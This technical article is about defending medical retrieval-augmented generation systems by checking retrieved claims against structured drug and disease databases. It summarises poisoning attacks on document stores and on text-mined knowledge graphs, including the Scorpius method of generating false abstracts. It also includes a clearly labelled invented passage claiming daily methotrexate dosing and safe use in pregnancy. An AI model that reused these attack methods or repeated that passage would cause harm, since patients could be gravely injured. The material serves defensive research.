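# Checking retrieved medical claims against structured drug and disease knowledge bases

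## Planted medical passages and the idea of a structured cross-check

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search program has just fetched from a document store. In medicine, the store may hold textbook chapters, journal abstracts or clinical guidance. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for using RAG: a model on its own has outdated knowledge, generates made-up content, and gives little sign of where its content comes from. But RAG also relies on the store being accurate, and a false text in the store can end up in an answer. Sometimes false texts get into the store by accident. A planted passage is a text that someone puts there on purpose so that the system will fetch it and answer wrongly.

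One defence is a structured cross-check, in which software extracts the medical claims from a text and compares them with a drug database, a catalogue of diseases or another organised record, ideally before the language model reads the text. The value of this check depends on how many planted falsehoods it catches and how much true text it discards. It cannot check claims that no database covers.

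### How a planted passage reaches the model

*The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes a typical small system with three steps: indexing, retrieval and generation. In indexing, a neural network called an encoder turns each stored text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In retrieval, the system encodes the question Q and scores every stored text T by S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T)), where f is the encoder and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It keeps the k texts with the highest scores, often five or ten. In generation, a language model uses those texts and the question to write an answer.

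No step in this sequence tests whether a text is true. A false passage about warfarin can be as close to a question about warfarin as a correct passage is.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) exploits that gap in a targeted attack. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the store. Each text must rank among the top k for the question and, once retrieved, lead the model to the chosen answer. The attacker could neither read the store nor query the model. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. It reached 97% on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, with five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones.

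*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) re-examined these attacks and found that a single planted text reproduced most of their successes. This is encouraging for a defence that examines passages one at a time, because such a defence would miss a text that misleads only in combination with a legitimate one. The paper also looked for such combinations. The system retrieved both texts in 149 of 311 candidate cases, but a genuine combined effect was rare.

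### The evidence from medicine

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of the problem, getting a chosen text retrieved, in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. They used three medical collections: textbooks (about 126,000 documents), the clinical reference StatPearls (about 301,000) and a random two million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. They tested each collection with three retrievers, five sets of medical questions and five kinds of planted content, for 225 combinations. A trial counted as a success if the planted document ranked first or second for its question.

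Success rates ranged from 0.58 to 1.0. They were 0.95 or higher in every combination for MedQA, a set of long exam questions, but only about 0.6 for one general-purpose retriever on shorter biomedical questions. For that same retriever, the angle between a question and the clean texts it fetched was around 70 degrees, so a text built around the question itself could easily match the question more closely. The attacker did not need the exact wording, since the success rate stayed at about 0.8 in most cases after GPT-4 rephrased the questions.

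The experiment measured only retrieval, not the answers, and most of the planted content was not medical misinformation (it included invented personal data). Texts normally enter PubMed through a journal, so the public's ability to read it does not expose it in the way Xian and colleagues argue. Planting text in a store that crawls the open web is easier.

The best numbers on how a bad document affects an answer come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025). The study used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. The questions came from two public test collections in which human assessors had already marked web documents as helpful or harmful. The researchers added adversarial documents that a language model had generated to mislead. Six models then answered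 each question with one document in the prompt, and a seventh model judged whether the answer took the correct side.

On neutrally worded general health questions, GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time with no document and 98.2% with a helpful one. Its accuracy fell to 37.7% with a harmful document written by a person, and to 4.4% with the most effective adversarial type, a text composed from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% with no document to 2.6% with that type. Accuracy stayed higher on COVID-19 questions (19.2% for GPT-4.1 with the same kind of text), and Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models more heavily against pandemic myths.

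Accuracy depends heavily on what other documents are in the prompt. When the user's wording leaned toward the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of questions correctly with one of the worst documents alone. Adding a single helpful document raised that to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was often 100%. An imperfect filter can therefore still be useful, but one that discards the good passage along with the bad may not improve accuracy.

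The experiment supplied the documents directly, so it does not estimate how often a planted one would be retrieved. A further test ranked passages, and about 94% of the top ten for general health questions were adversarial. But adversarial texts already made up about 77% of the documents in that pool, a much higher share than any sensible document store would contain.

A model may not notice that a passage it is reading is false. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions with the trial reports that answer them and replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, a household object, or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly answered as if the trials were real. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, they answered "uncertain" only a little more often for the swapped treatments than for the real ones,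 with an average increase below 13 percentage points for every model. Without the trial reports, the same models were more often unsure, so they had some of the relevant knowledge, but the evidence in the prompt overrode it. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and the exact percentages may not carry over. Still, it seems unwise to leave the checking to the model that is reading the passage.

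### What the check compares

Before a computer can check a paragraph against a database, it has to reduce the paragraph to triples. Each triple states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "methotrexate, may treat, rheumatoid arthritis". A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples in which drugs, diseases and symptoms are the points, and typed relations ("treats", "causes", "is contraindicated in") are the lines between them.

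An ontology gives each concept in a field one identity, lists the names people use for it, and records which concepts are subtypes of others. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Unified Medical Language System, which joins more than 200 biomedical vocabularies, to match "haemoptysis" in a text to "Hemoptysis" in a graph. Matching names to entries is called entity linking. The database, graph or ontology that the software checks against is called the reference source.

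*MedRAGChecker* (2026) illustrates the value of a structured cross-check with the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. A badly chosen passage may support this claim word for word, so a program that only compares the claim with the passage will approve it. A reference source that lists the contraindication (aspirin can bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in these children) contradicts the claim.

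Each check of a claim has one of three results:

- Supported: the reference source contains the fact or something that implies it.
- Contradicted: the reference source contains something incompatible with the claim.
- Not covered: the reference source has nothing either way.

The third outcome can easily be counted as "false" if the programmer wants a yes or no answer, and a true report of a new drug would then fail the check. Zhou and colleagues label a claim "unverifiable" when its terms match nothing in the graph, and leave it out of the score. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), which checks medical claims against retrieved literature instead of a database, uses a similar split and adds a fourth label, "ambiguous", for cases where the sources disagree, which are common in medicine.

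Coverage is the share of claims that the reference source addresses, and it will vary a lot by subject. Some of the questions that Amirshahi and colleagues used concern duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples, and a drug database is unlikely to have an entry for either. The source's age also matters. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that knowledge graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind clinical knowledge.

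### Where to put it

The earliest point to check a document is when it is added to the document store. The software can process the whole document with plenty of time and only has to do so once, but the user's question isn't yet available. Xian and colleagues built a detector for this stage that compares the embedding of each new document with those of known clean ones. It removed more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts, but it contains no medical knowledge, needs a list of questions to protect, and sets its threshold so that about 5% of the clean reference documents are wrongly flagged. A structured check at this stage would have to cover every claim in every document, including the great majority that no user will ever ask about, and repeat the work when the reference source changes.

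Between retrieval and generation, the software has the question and a handful of passages, so it can identify which claims bear on the question and drop one passage while keeping the rest. Checking at this point makes the user wait longer. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) filters planted texts at this stage by their statistical properties. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025), which has a medical purpose, also works at this stage. It ties every statement to a retrieved document and declines to answer when the documents do not support an answer. However, a planted passage is also a retrieved document, and a well-written one may pass as support, so an outside reference source would help detect it.

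The last point at which the software can run the check is on the finished answer. There is only one short text to check, and the check can catch the model's own inventions as well as falsehoods from the document store. If the answer fails, the software can withhold it or ask for another. But the answer may blend several passages, so the software cannot identify which document to remove without more work. It also cannot detect what a planted passage caused the model to leave out.

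Most published tests of database checks apply them to a model's output. Zhou and colleagues score five models' answers to medical questions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a knowledge-graph screen that was run on the output of models trained on poisoned text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also separates the two uses, advising hospitals to check the provenance of retrieved content and to check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases. Results on answers are only a rough guide to results on passages. A model's answer tends to be short and direct, while a retrieved passage may be long and hedged, and a planted one is written to get past the check.

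### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a check examines 1,000 passages, catches 90% of the planted ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged passages that are actually planted depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all passages that are planted.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless passages | 900 | 990 |
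| Planted and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless but flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Recall (share of planted passages flagged) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity (share of harmless passages left alone) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision (share of flagged passages that are planted) | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low when either one is low. Both columns show the same check, but eleven out of twelve flags in the second column are false alarms.

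The effect can make people look worse than they are. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the poisoned texts among 200. Their average F1 was 0.49 when 10% of the texts were poisoned, 0.37 at 5%, 0.23 at 2.5% and 0.09 at 1%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the poisoned texts blend in. But a reader with a constant recall of 0.81 and specificity of 0.83 would score 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.09 at those rates, so a similar decline could occur without any loss of skill. The study had only two readers, and only two poisoned texts at the 1% rate, so its figures support few further conclusions.

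The base rate of planted texts also depends on where the check is done. For a single targeted question, PoisonedRAG's store held five planted texts among 2.7 million. Checking every text as it enters the store, even with an excellent specificity of 0.99, would flag about 26,800 harmless texts in the search for those five. After retrieval, planted passages may be the majority of the few fetched for a question under attack. But most questions are not under attack, so the base rate after retrieval could also be very low over a day's traffic.

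The reference source's coverage limits how many harmful claims a check can catch. If the source has entries relevant to 60 of 100 harmful claims, a check that flags only contradicted claims cannot have a recall above 0.60, however good the software. A check that also flagged uncovered claims could exceed this limit, but it would flag every true claim the database lacks.

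## Choosing the databases to check against

Coverage depends first on the kinds of facts a reference source contains. Some sources list drug names, while others list what drugs treat, which drugs are dangerous together, or which symptoms go with a disease. A practical system will probably need several sources and a way to match names across them.

### Drug names and strengths

RxNorm is the National Library of Medicine's naming system for drugs sold in the United States. Different computer systems write the same product in different ways, such as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET". The library's *RxNorm Overview* explains that RxNorm groups such names into one concept. Each concept has a number (198013 for this one) and a standard name, "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" in this case, and is linked to the drug's ingredient, dose form and any brand names.

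RxNorm's own relations connect only products, ingredients, dose forms and brands, so they cannot be used to check whether naproxen helps with gout. They are more useful for checking a claim that naproxen comes in a 2,500 mg tablet. But a missing entry is weak evidence that no such tablet exists, because it only means that none of the library's twelve outside suppliers sent that name. RxNorm also leaves out dietary supplements, foods, contrast media and homeopathic products. The lack of supplements is a problem for a document store that takes in web pages, where supplements are a common subject.

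The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Release Notes* (2026) for 1 June count 14,641 active ingredient entries, 17,563 generic products (each with an ingredient, strength and dose form) and 9,695 branded ones. A checker should also load the 20,254 obsolete generic products, since older documents may mention them.

The library issues a full release each month and adds newly approved drugs each week. Access is free, but users need an account, and some suppliers' data require a separate licence. Downloading a smaller file of currently prescribable drugs requires no licence.

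A naming system can also merge products that a checker needs to keep apart. Victoza and Saxenda both contain liraglutide, but doctors prescribe Victoza for diabetes and Saxenda, which has a higher maximum dose, for weight loss. The two shared one generic entry until the National Library of Medicine (2026) separated them in its 2 March release. Before then, a program that matched names at the generic level could have checked a correct statement about Saxenda against facts about Victoza.

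### Treatments, contraindications and interactions

The official label is the best starting point for claims about approved uses, doses and contraindications. In the United States, manufacturers submit labels to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as structured product labels, and the National Library of Medicine publishes them on DailyMed, a free website. The structure consists mainly of standard sections, such as "Contraindications" and "Dosage and administration". The text inside a section is mostly ordinary prose, so software can find the right section easily but still has to extract the facts. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Frequently Asked Questions* explain that label pages on DailyMed carry RxNorm numbers, typically refreshed each week. A program can use these numbers to find a drug's label from its name.

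Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for a purpose the regulator has not approved, and sometimes good evidence supports this. A checker should therefore count a use missing from the label as "not covered".

MED-RT, from the US Veterans Health Administration, is easier for software to use because it already consists of triples. Its relations include "may treat" and "contraindicated with". However, a triple seldom includes the dose, the patient's age or the severity of the disease, and a contraindication may depend on any of these.

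DrugBank describes drugs, the proteins they act on and their interactions with other drugs. *OptimusKG* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues) lists DrugBank version 5.1.13 under a licence that forbids commercial use. DDInter is a free academic database that focuses on drug interactions and grades their severity. Interaction databases often disagree about which combinations are dangerous, so a system may need more than one.

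Hospitals and pharmacies usually buy drug information from commercial suppliers. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm* page lists four whose vocabularies RxNorm links to: First Databank, Micromedex, Multum and Gold Standard. A program can identify a drug through RxNorm and then look it up in whichever of these products the hospital has licensed. The contents are proprietary, which makes it harder for outside researchers to examine the entries or repeat a test.

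Commercial databases change often. Canvas Medical (2026), which makes health-record software, logged 39 additions, 14 removals and 92 changes in a First Databank update on 28 July. The removals included an acyclovir 50 mg buccal tablet, which releases the drug inside the mouth. The log lists the tablet as no longer available, but a passage reporting that it worked in a trial could still be true. A checker therefore shouldn't treat a drug's removal as evidence that it is ineffective or unsafe.

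### Diseases and symptoms

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), also from the National Library of Medicine, is most useful here for entity linking. It comes out only in May and November. The library warns that the UMLS copy of RxNorm is always a few months old (the November edition, for example, would contain September's drug data), so a checker should fetch RxNorm directly.

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records, with monthly international releases. Its relations mostly define concepts. For instance, it records ethanol as the causative agent of certain disorders. These definitions help a checker recognise that one disease is a subtype of another, but they are not a guide to treatment. SNOMED CT is free to use in member countries, but users elsewhere may have to pay.

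Much of the upkeep concerns wording. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists the British spelling "sulphate" as a new synonym for 429 concepts. It also describes a review of more than 100 concepts involving ethanol, in which editors made "alcohol" the preferred term. Even small changes like these matter because a checker can't look up the fact it needs if it fails to match a name.

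The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a vocabulary of symptoms, signs and other abnormalities, with records linking them to diseases. It is strongest on rare and genetic conditions. OptimusKG, a large knowledge graph, takes most of its disease–symptom information from HPO and has fields for how often a feature occurs, the age at which it starts, and the sexes it affects. Another field records that a feature is absent from a disease. This is valuable because most databases list only positive facts, which makes it hard to tell whether an unlisted link is false or just missing from the database.

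Orphanet, run by the French medical research institute Inserm, catalogues rare diseases and their associated genes and clinical features. SNOMED International annually updates a map between its disease entries and Orphanet's. Vittor and colleagues list the HPO vocabulary and Orphanet's ontology as licensed for reuse with attribution. Neither source is well suited to checking a passage on the usual symptoms of flu.

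### Research graphs

A research graph saves a developer from joining these sources by hand. PrimeKG, from Harvard, has more than 120,000 nodes of ten types and a permissive licence. Its links between drugs and diseases distinguish indications, contraindications and off-label uses, so it suits a medical checker unusually well. Like any published snapshot, it can go out of date between releases.

OptimusKG, from the same laboratory, has 190,531 nodes and 21,813,816 links in 26 categories. Its total size is a poor guide to its coverage of medical claims, because most of the links have little to do with clinical advice. Disease–gene links make up 44.6% of the total, and links between body parts and genes another 40.3%. The 1,345,376 drug–drug links, 157,144 disease–phenotype links, 70,442 drug–disease links and 13,758 drug–phenotype links together make up about 7%.

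A checker must also account for what a link means. OptimusKG's drug–disease links can include the highest clinical trial phase that the drug reached for that disease. A link based on an early trial shows only that someone tested the treatment. Software that looked only for a link between the drug and the disease could return "supported" for a drug that failed.

Vittor and colleagues tested the graph with PaperQA3, an AI agent that searches scientific literature. The agent found some evidence for 70.0% of the 4,708 links it checked. The figure was 69.2% for links sampled around drugs and 65.0% for those sampled around diseases. As a control, the researchers submitted 1,000 pairs that the graph did not connect, and the agent found some evidence for 16.6% of them.

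Vittor and colleagues think many of the unsupported links come from experimental data that no paper has yet discussed. This seems likely for the gene activity links, which make up nearly half of the unsupported links. The explanation is less reassuring for the 118 unsupported drug–drug links, since the test cannot distinguish an early finding from an error.

The software that builds OptimusKG is free to reuse, but each imported dataset keeps its own licence, and several of those licences prohibit commercial use. A company may have to remove those datasets, which would reduce coverage.

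### Curated sources and text-mined sources

In an expert-curated source, a person with relevant training reads the evidence and approves each entry. This is slow and expensive, and the source will miss recent or obscure facts. In a text-mined source, software extracts triples from papers. The software can process millions of abstracts, so coverage is usually wider, but it may also extract false claims.

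Databases often mix the two approaches. DRKG, a graph built to find new uses for existing drugs, combines curated databases with relations that software extracted from abstracts. BIOS relies much more heavily on automatic extraction. Even OptimusKG, which draws on structured sources, includes OnSIDES, a database of side effects that a language model extracted from FDA labels. OnSIDES may contain extraction errors, but planting a false drug label would be much harder for an attacker than planting a false paper.

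Text mining can undermine a defence against planted passages, because the reference source may take in the same false paper as the document store. The check then compares the paper against itself and returns "supported". This is worse than "not covered", because it gives the system an apparent reason to trust the passage.

Yang, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024) that a single false abstract can distort a text-mined knowledge graph. Their program, Scorpius, starts with a drug to promote and a target disease. It searches the part of the graph around them for a missing link to add, and scores each candidate on how much it would promote the drug and how plausible it would look. It then finds a real sentence that expresses the same kind of relation and substitutes the names from the new link. ChatGPT expands the sentence into an abstract,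 and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites it.

The researchers mixed the false abstract with 3,818,528 real ones and extracted a graph of about 60,000 drugs, diseases and genes. A second program then ranked every drug by its apparent relevance to the disease. Adding one false abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

This result measures a ranking, whereas a structured cross-check usually looks up a particular triple. To avoid detection, Scorpius may add a link other than the direct one between the drug and the disease, so a checker looking for the direct link might find nothing.

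Another experiment in the paper comes closer to what a checker does. The researchers chose 2,000 drug–disease pairs that the graph did not connect. For each pair, they took a real abstract and replaced its drug and disease with the chosen ones. Each of the four extraction methods they tried wrongly connected at least 30% of the pairs. When they also replaced 60% of the words in the abstract, each method still wrongly connected at least 20%.

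The way the graph handles disagreement helps explain this. When sentences express different relations between the same drug and disease, the graph uses the relation that the majority express. If no other paper links the two, the false abstract alone determines the relation. This could also explain why rare and new drugs were easier to promote, although Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

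A strict filter on suspicious links made the attack much less effective, but it also removed many real links. When GPT-4 screened the abstracts instead, 78.2% of the false ones passed even at a stringent setting. Newer models may do better, but attackers can use them too.

A graph built from preprints was easier to manipulate than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to manipulate, but the attack still worked on one with 120,000 nodes when filtering was weak. The researchers added their abstracts directly to the collection, so the experiment did not test how easily an attacker could publish one, though posting one to a preprint server may not be very hard.

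Curated sources can also contain false claims, since curators read papers and can believe a false one. But an attacker has to persuade a specialist rather than get a false claim past an extraction program. For a safety check, it seems sensible to use curated sources to decide whether a claim is supported and text-mined ones mainly to find evidence for a person to review.

### Keeping a record of origin

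A record of origin shows where an entry came from. At a minimum, it should identify the original document or database, the date, and whether a person or a program made the entry. A checker could then ignore all preprints, or all links supported by only one paper. If a journal retracts a paper, the checker could remove every entry that depends on it. It could also ignore any entry taken from the document it is checking, so that a planted paper could not be used to confirm its own claims.

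OptimusKG provides some of the source information a checker needs. Each link lists the database that supplied it and any earlier databases that one drew from, so a developer can, for example, exclude everything from OnSIDES. The format for disease–phenotype links also has fields for references, the curator and the date. But the format for disease–gene links stores the number of supporting publications, which isn't enough for a checker to find and remove a retracted paper.

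Requiring several papers gives limited protection, since an attacker can write several. It works better if the papers also come from different research groups and a curated source agrees.

### When an entry is out of date

An old reference source may lack a new drug altogether, in which case the result is "not covered", which a well-designed system can handle. It is more serious when the source still contains advice that regulators have withdrawn, because the check will then contradict a true passage.

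A database that still contains an old rule can contradict a passage that correctly reports the new one. For example, US labels for metformin, a common diabetes drug, used to rule it out for patients whose blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was above a fixed limit. On 8 April 2016, the FDA announced a label change that allowed metformin for patients with mildly reduced kidney function and some with moderately reduced function. Metformin is still contraindicated when kidney function is very poor, so a correct entry has to include the degree of impairment, which a short triple such as "metformin, contraindicated with, kidney disease" omits.

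A database with a recent release date can still contain older information, because delays build up as information passes from one source to another. OptimusKG uses the 1 November 2023 edition of DrugCentral, a database of approved drugs and their uses. RxNorm's 1 June 2026 release used FDA label data from 23 May, but its drug information from SNOMED CT's US edition dated from 31 January.

Updates can also stop without much warning. The National Library of Medicine produced no monthly RxNorm release in November 2025 and no weekly ones in October or November, according to its *RxNorm Release Notes* (2025) for 1 December. The December release still used DrugBank data from 4 September. A checker that relied on RxNorm would have received no new drug names for about two months.

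A system can reduce these errors by storing the date of each entry and looking up the current label when a newer passage disagrees with an older entry. It should not trust a passage just because it is newer, since an attacker can put any date on a planted passage.

The table below matches common types of claim with the sources that can help to check them.

| Type of claim | Usable sources | Main limitation |
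|---|---|---|
| A drug has this name, ingredient or strength | RxNorm | Covers the US market and omits supplements |
| A drug treats a disease | DailyMed labels, MED-RT, PrimeKG | Labels omit off-label uses |
| A dose is within the recommended range | DailyMed labels, First Databank | Labels need text extraction, and First Databank needs a paid licence |
| A drug is unsafe for certain patients | DailyMed labels, MED-RT, PrimeKG | Triples may omit age, dose or severity |
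| Two drugs interact | DDInter, DrugBank, First Databank | Databases disagree |
| A drug causes a side effect | DailyMed labels, OnSIDES | OnSIDES may contain extraction errors |
| A disease causes a symptom | HPO, Orphanet | Strongest on rare diseases |
| One disease is a subtype of another | SNOMED CT, UMLS | Gives no treatment advice |
| A test can diagnose a disease | SNOMED CT and UMLS, for matching names | Matching the names does not confirm the link |
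| Researchers have tried a drug for a disease | OptimusKG | A trial does not prove that the drug works |

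## Turning a passage into claims a database can answer

A structured cross-check looks up only the claims that software has extracted from a passage, so an extraction error can make a false passage look correct or a true one look wrong.

The following passage is an invented example of what an attacker might plant. Four of its five claims are false, and acting on them could kill someone.

> **INVENTED AND FALSE:** Methotrexate (MTX) is an established treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Adults usually take 15 mg by mouth every day. If a urinary infection develops, Bactrim can be added without monitoring. MTX is also suitable during pregnancy. A negative RF rules the disease out.

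Only the first sentence of the passage is true. A usual dose of methotrexate is 15 mg a week, and taking that much every day can cause fatal poisoning. Bactrim is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic combination that can dangerously suppress the bone marrow in someone taking methotrexate. Methotrexate can kill or damage a fetus. RF stands for rheumatoid factor, an antibody that a substantial minority of people with rheumatoid arthritis do not have.

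### The steps

1. Split the passage into single claims that each make sense alone. The second sentence never names its drug, so the software has to add "methotrexate". In the last sentence, "the disease" becomes "rheumatoid arthritis".
2. Find the drugs, diseases, tests and quantities in each claim.
3. Link each name to an identifier. "MTX" and "methotrexate" should lead to the same RxNorm entry, and "Bactrim" should lead to its two ingredients.
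4. Choose a relation that the reference source uses, such as "may treat" or "contraindicated with".
5. Attach whatever limits or reverses the claim: negation, the patients it applies to, the route, the timing, any condition, and how certain the writer sounds.

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) implements several of these steps to keep a simulated patient's statements consistent with a medical record. A language model splits each statement into claims and discards non-medical content such as hesitation. An encoder compares each claim with 80,645 stored embeddings of UMLS terms and fetches the five closest, along with details such as a drug's class and the conditions it treats. The language model then judges each claim with the original statement included in its input. This is sensible because the model may catch a "not" that the extracted claim lost.

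One of their rules passes a vague claim if no stored term is close to it. This is reasonable for a patient who says "I feel weird", but it would not suit a filter for planted passages, because a claim about an invented drug might pass too. A filter should label such a claim "not covered".

Finding a name includes finding exactly where it starts and ends. *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models* warns that linking goes wrong when software fails to separate a substance from the dosage instruction beside it. If the software treated "methotrexate 15 mg" as a drug name, it might match that name to a 15 mg tablet or to nothing, and the record would lose the dose.

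### What a triple leaves out

The table shows a record for each claim in the example.

| Claim in the passage | Plain triple | Fields the triple cannot hold | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate treats the disease | methotrexate, may treat, rheumatoid arthritis | None that matter here | Yes |
| Adults take 15 mg every day | methotrexate, has dose, 15 mg | Frequency: daily. Route: oral. Population: adults. Disease: rheumatoid arthritis | No |
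| Bactrim can be added without monitoring | methotrexate, taken with, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Monitoring: none. Condition: urinary infection | No |
| It is suitable in pregnancy | methotrexate, contraindicated with, pregnancy | Negated: yes. Disease: rheumatoid arthritis | No |
| A negative RF rules the disease out | rheumatoid factor, associated with, rheumatoid arthritis | Test result: negative. Direction: rules out. Certainty: definite | No |

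A check that used only the triples, without the extra fields, could return "supported" for all four false claims. The dose triple is identical to the one that software would extract from a correct sentence about 15 mg a week. People do take the two drugs together, and rheumatoid factor is associated with rheumatoid arthritis. The pregnancy triple has become a correct warning, because MED-RT has a relation for "contraindicated with" but the plain triple has no place for "not".

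Hospital software already uses fuller records for doses. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes MiADE, a program for University College London Hospitals that records dose, frequency, duration and route in separate fields. The dose can be a range, and the frequency can include a note that the patient takes the drug only as required. In *Automatic Posology Structuration*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) divide the timing further into a frequency, a period and a unit of time. In that format, the false methotrexate dose has a frequency of 1, a period of 1 and the unit "day". The correct dose differs only in its unit, which is "week".

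### Matching names to entries

Linking is harder than looking up words in a list, because writers use synonyms, abbreviations and partial names. *LongBEL* (Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin, 2026) compared several linking programs on MedMentions, a collection of PubMed abstracts in which people have marked terms and matched them to UMLS. The share of terms for which a program's first choice was correct ranged from 53.8% for scispaCy, a widely used dictionary-based tool, to 80.6% for a combination of the paper's own models. scispaCy's task was harder because it searched all of UMLS, while the other programs searched a smaller set. All the programs received the location of each term in advance, so a complete system would make further errors in finding the terms.

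MedMentions covers much more than drugs and diseases. On two narrower collections, NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals), *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026) found that a language model with a retrieval step linked names about as well as programs trained on those collections. Developers may therefore be able to build a linker without thousands of labelled examples.

However, those two collections are a poor test of how a program handles ambiguous names, because it hardly ever has to choose between meanings. In *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026) found that each written name refers to an average of 1.01 different entries in NCBI-Disease and 1.02 in BC5CDR. About 91% of the NCBI-Disease abstracts also date from before 2000, so a high score on that collection is weak evidence that a program can link the name of a recent drug.

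Ambiguity does the most damage in abbreviations. Remaki and colleagues give the example of "PET" in a note about a pregnant woman with severe high blood pressure and protein in her urine. A program that used only the nearby text linked "PET" to petechial haemorrhage, a form of bleeding, instead of pre-eclamptic toxaemia. An otherwise identical program that also used the whole document and its own earlier links was more accurate on MedMentions, at 79.3% compared with 75.0%.

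The methotrexate passage also has ambiguous abbreviations. "MTX" can also mean mitoxantrone, a cancer drug, but the passage spells out methotrexate first. It never spells out "RF", which can also stand for respiratory failure or rheumatic fever. Software that processed only the last sentence would have little context for interpreting the abbreviations, so it should link names before discarding the rest of the passage.

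### Brand and generic names

A language model may handle two names for the same drug differently even when it can match them. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* with a dataset called RABBITS. They used RxNorm to pair generic names with brand names, then swapped one for the other in 378 medical exam questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Two doctors reviewed the results and removed questions that the swap had made wrong or unclear.

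Accuracy fell by about 4% on average when brand names replaced generic ones. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models correctly matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time on multiple-choice questions. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025), which reused RABBITS and its 550 common drugs, also describes its models as almost perfect at this matching.

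Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised the original questions, which mostly use generic names. They found overlapping text for 99% of the MedQA test questions in Dolma, a public collection of training text. If memorisation explains most of the drop, the effect on claim extraction may be smaller, since a planted passage is new text. The models are also two years old. But it takes little work to look up each brand in RxNorm and replace it with its ingredients before a language model does anything else with the claim. In the example, this would replace "Bactrim" with a name that an interaction database is more likely to list.

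The software should also use the lookup, rather than the model, to decide whether a drug exists. Many drug names have endings that show their class, such as "-pril" or "-olol", and a model can use the ending to guess. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested, and appeared to rely on the name's parts for another 12–18%. A model like this could give an invented "-pril" drug a plausible class and treat it as real. If RxNorm has no match, the software should leave the name unlinked.

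### Choosing the relation

Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested four recent open models on BioREDirect, whose test set has 400 PubMed abstracts and 6,036 hand-labelled relations. The models received the names in advance, along with descriptions of each relation type and a few examples. The best F1 was 0.68 for identifying which pairs of names were related, but 0.44 when the type of relation also had to be right. A smaller model trained on the labelled data scored 0.75 and 0.56.

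Much of the gap came from "Association", a label for relations with no clear mechanism. The language models often replaced it with a more specific relation, such as one thing increasing another. Mraz and colleagues see this as reading too much into the text, though they also found cases where the more specific answer was arguably better than the human label. Such over-reading could cause errors in a structured cross-check. If a paper reports that methotrexate "has been linked to" a lung condition, a model might extract "methotrexate, may treat, lung condition", and the database might then contradict a claim that isn't in the paper.

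These scores are an imperfect guide to the relations a medical checker needs. BioREDirect uses one label for "inhibits", "treats" and "decreases", and the test set had no examples of its drug interaction label. One of the Gemma models reached 0.61 on the label that includes "treats", well above the overall figure. In the same study, asking about one pair of names at a time found more of the real relations than asking for all relations at once, but it also produced more false ones and took more computing.

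### Extracting doses

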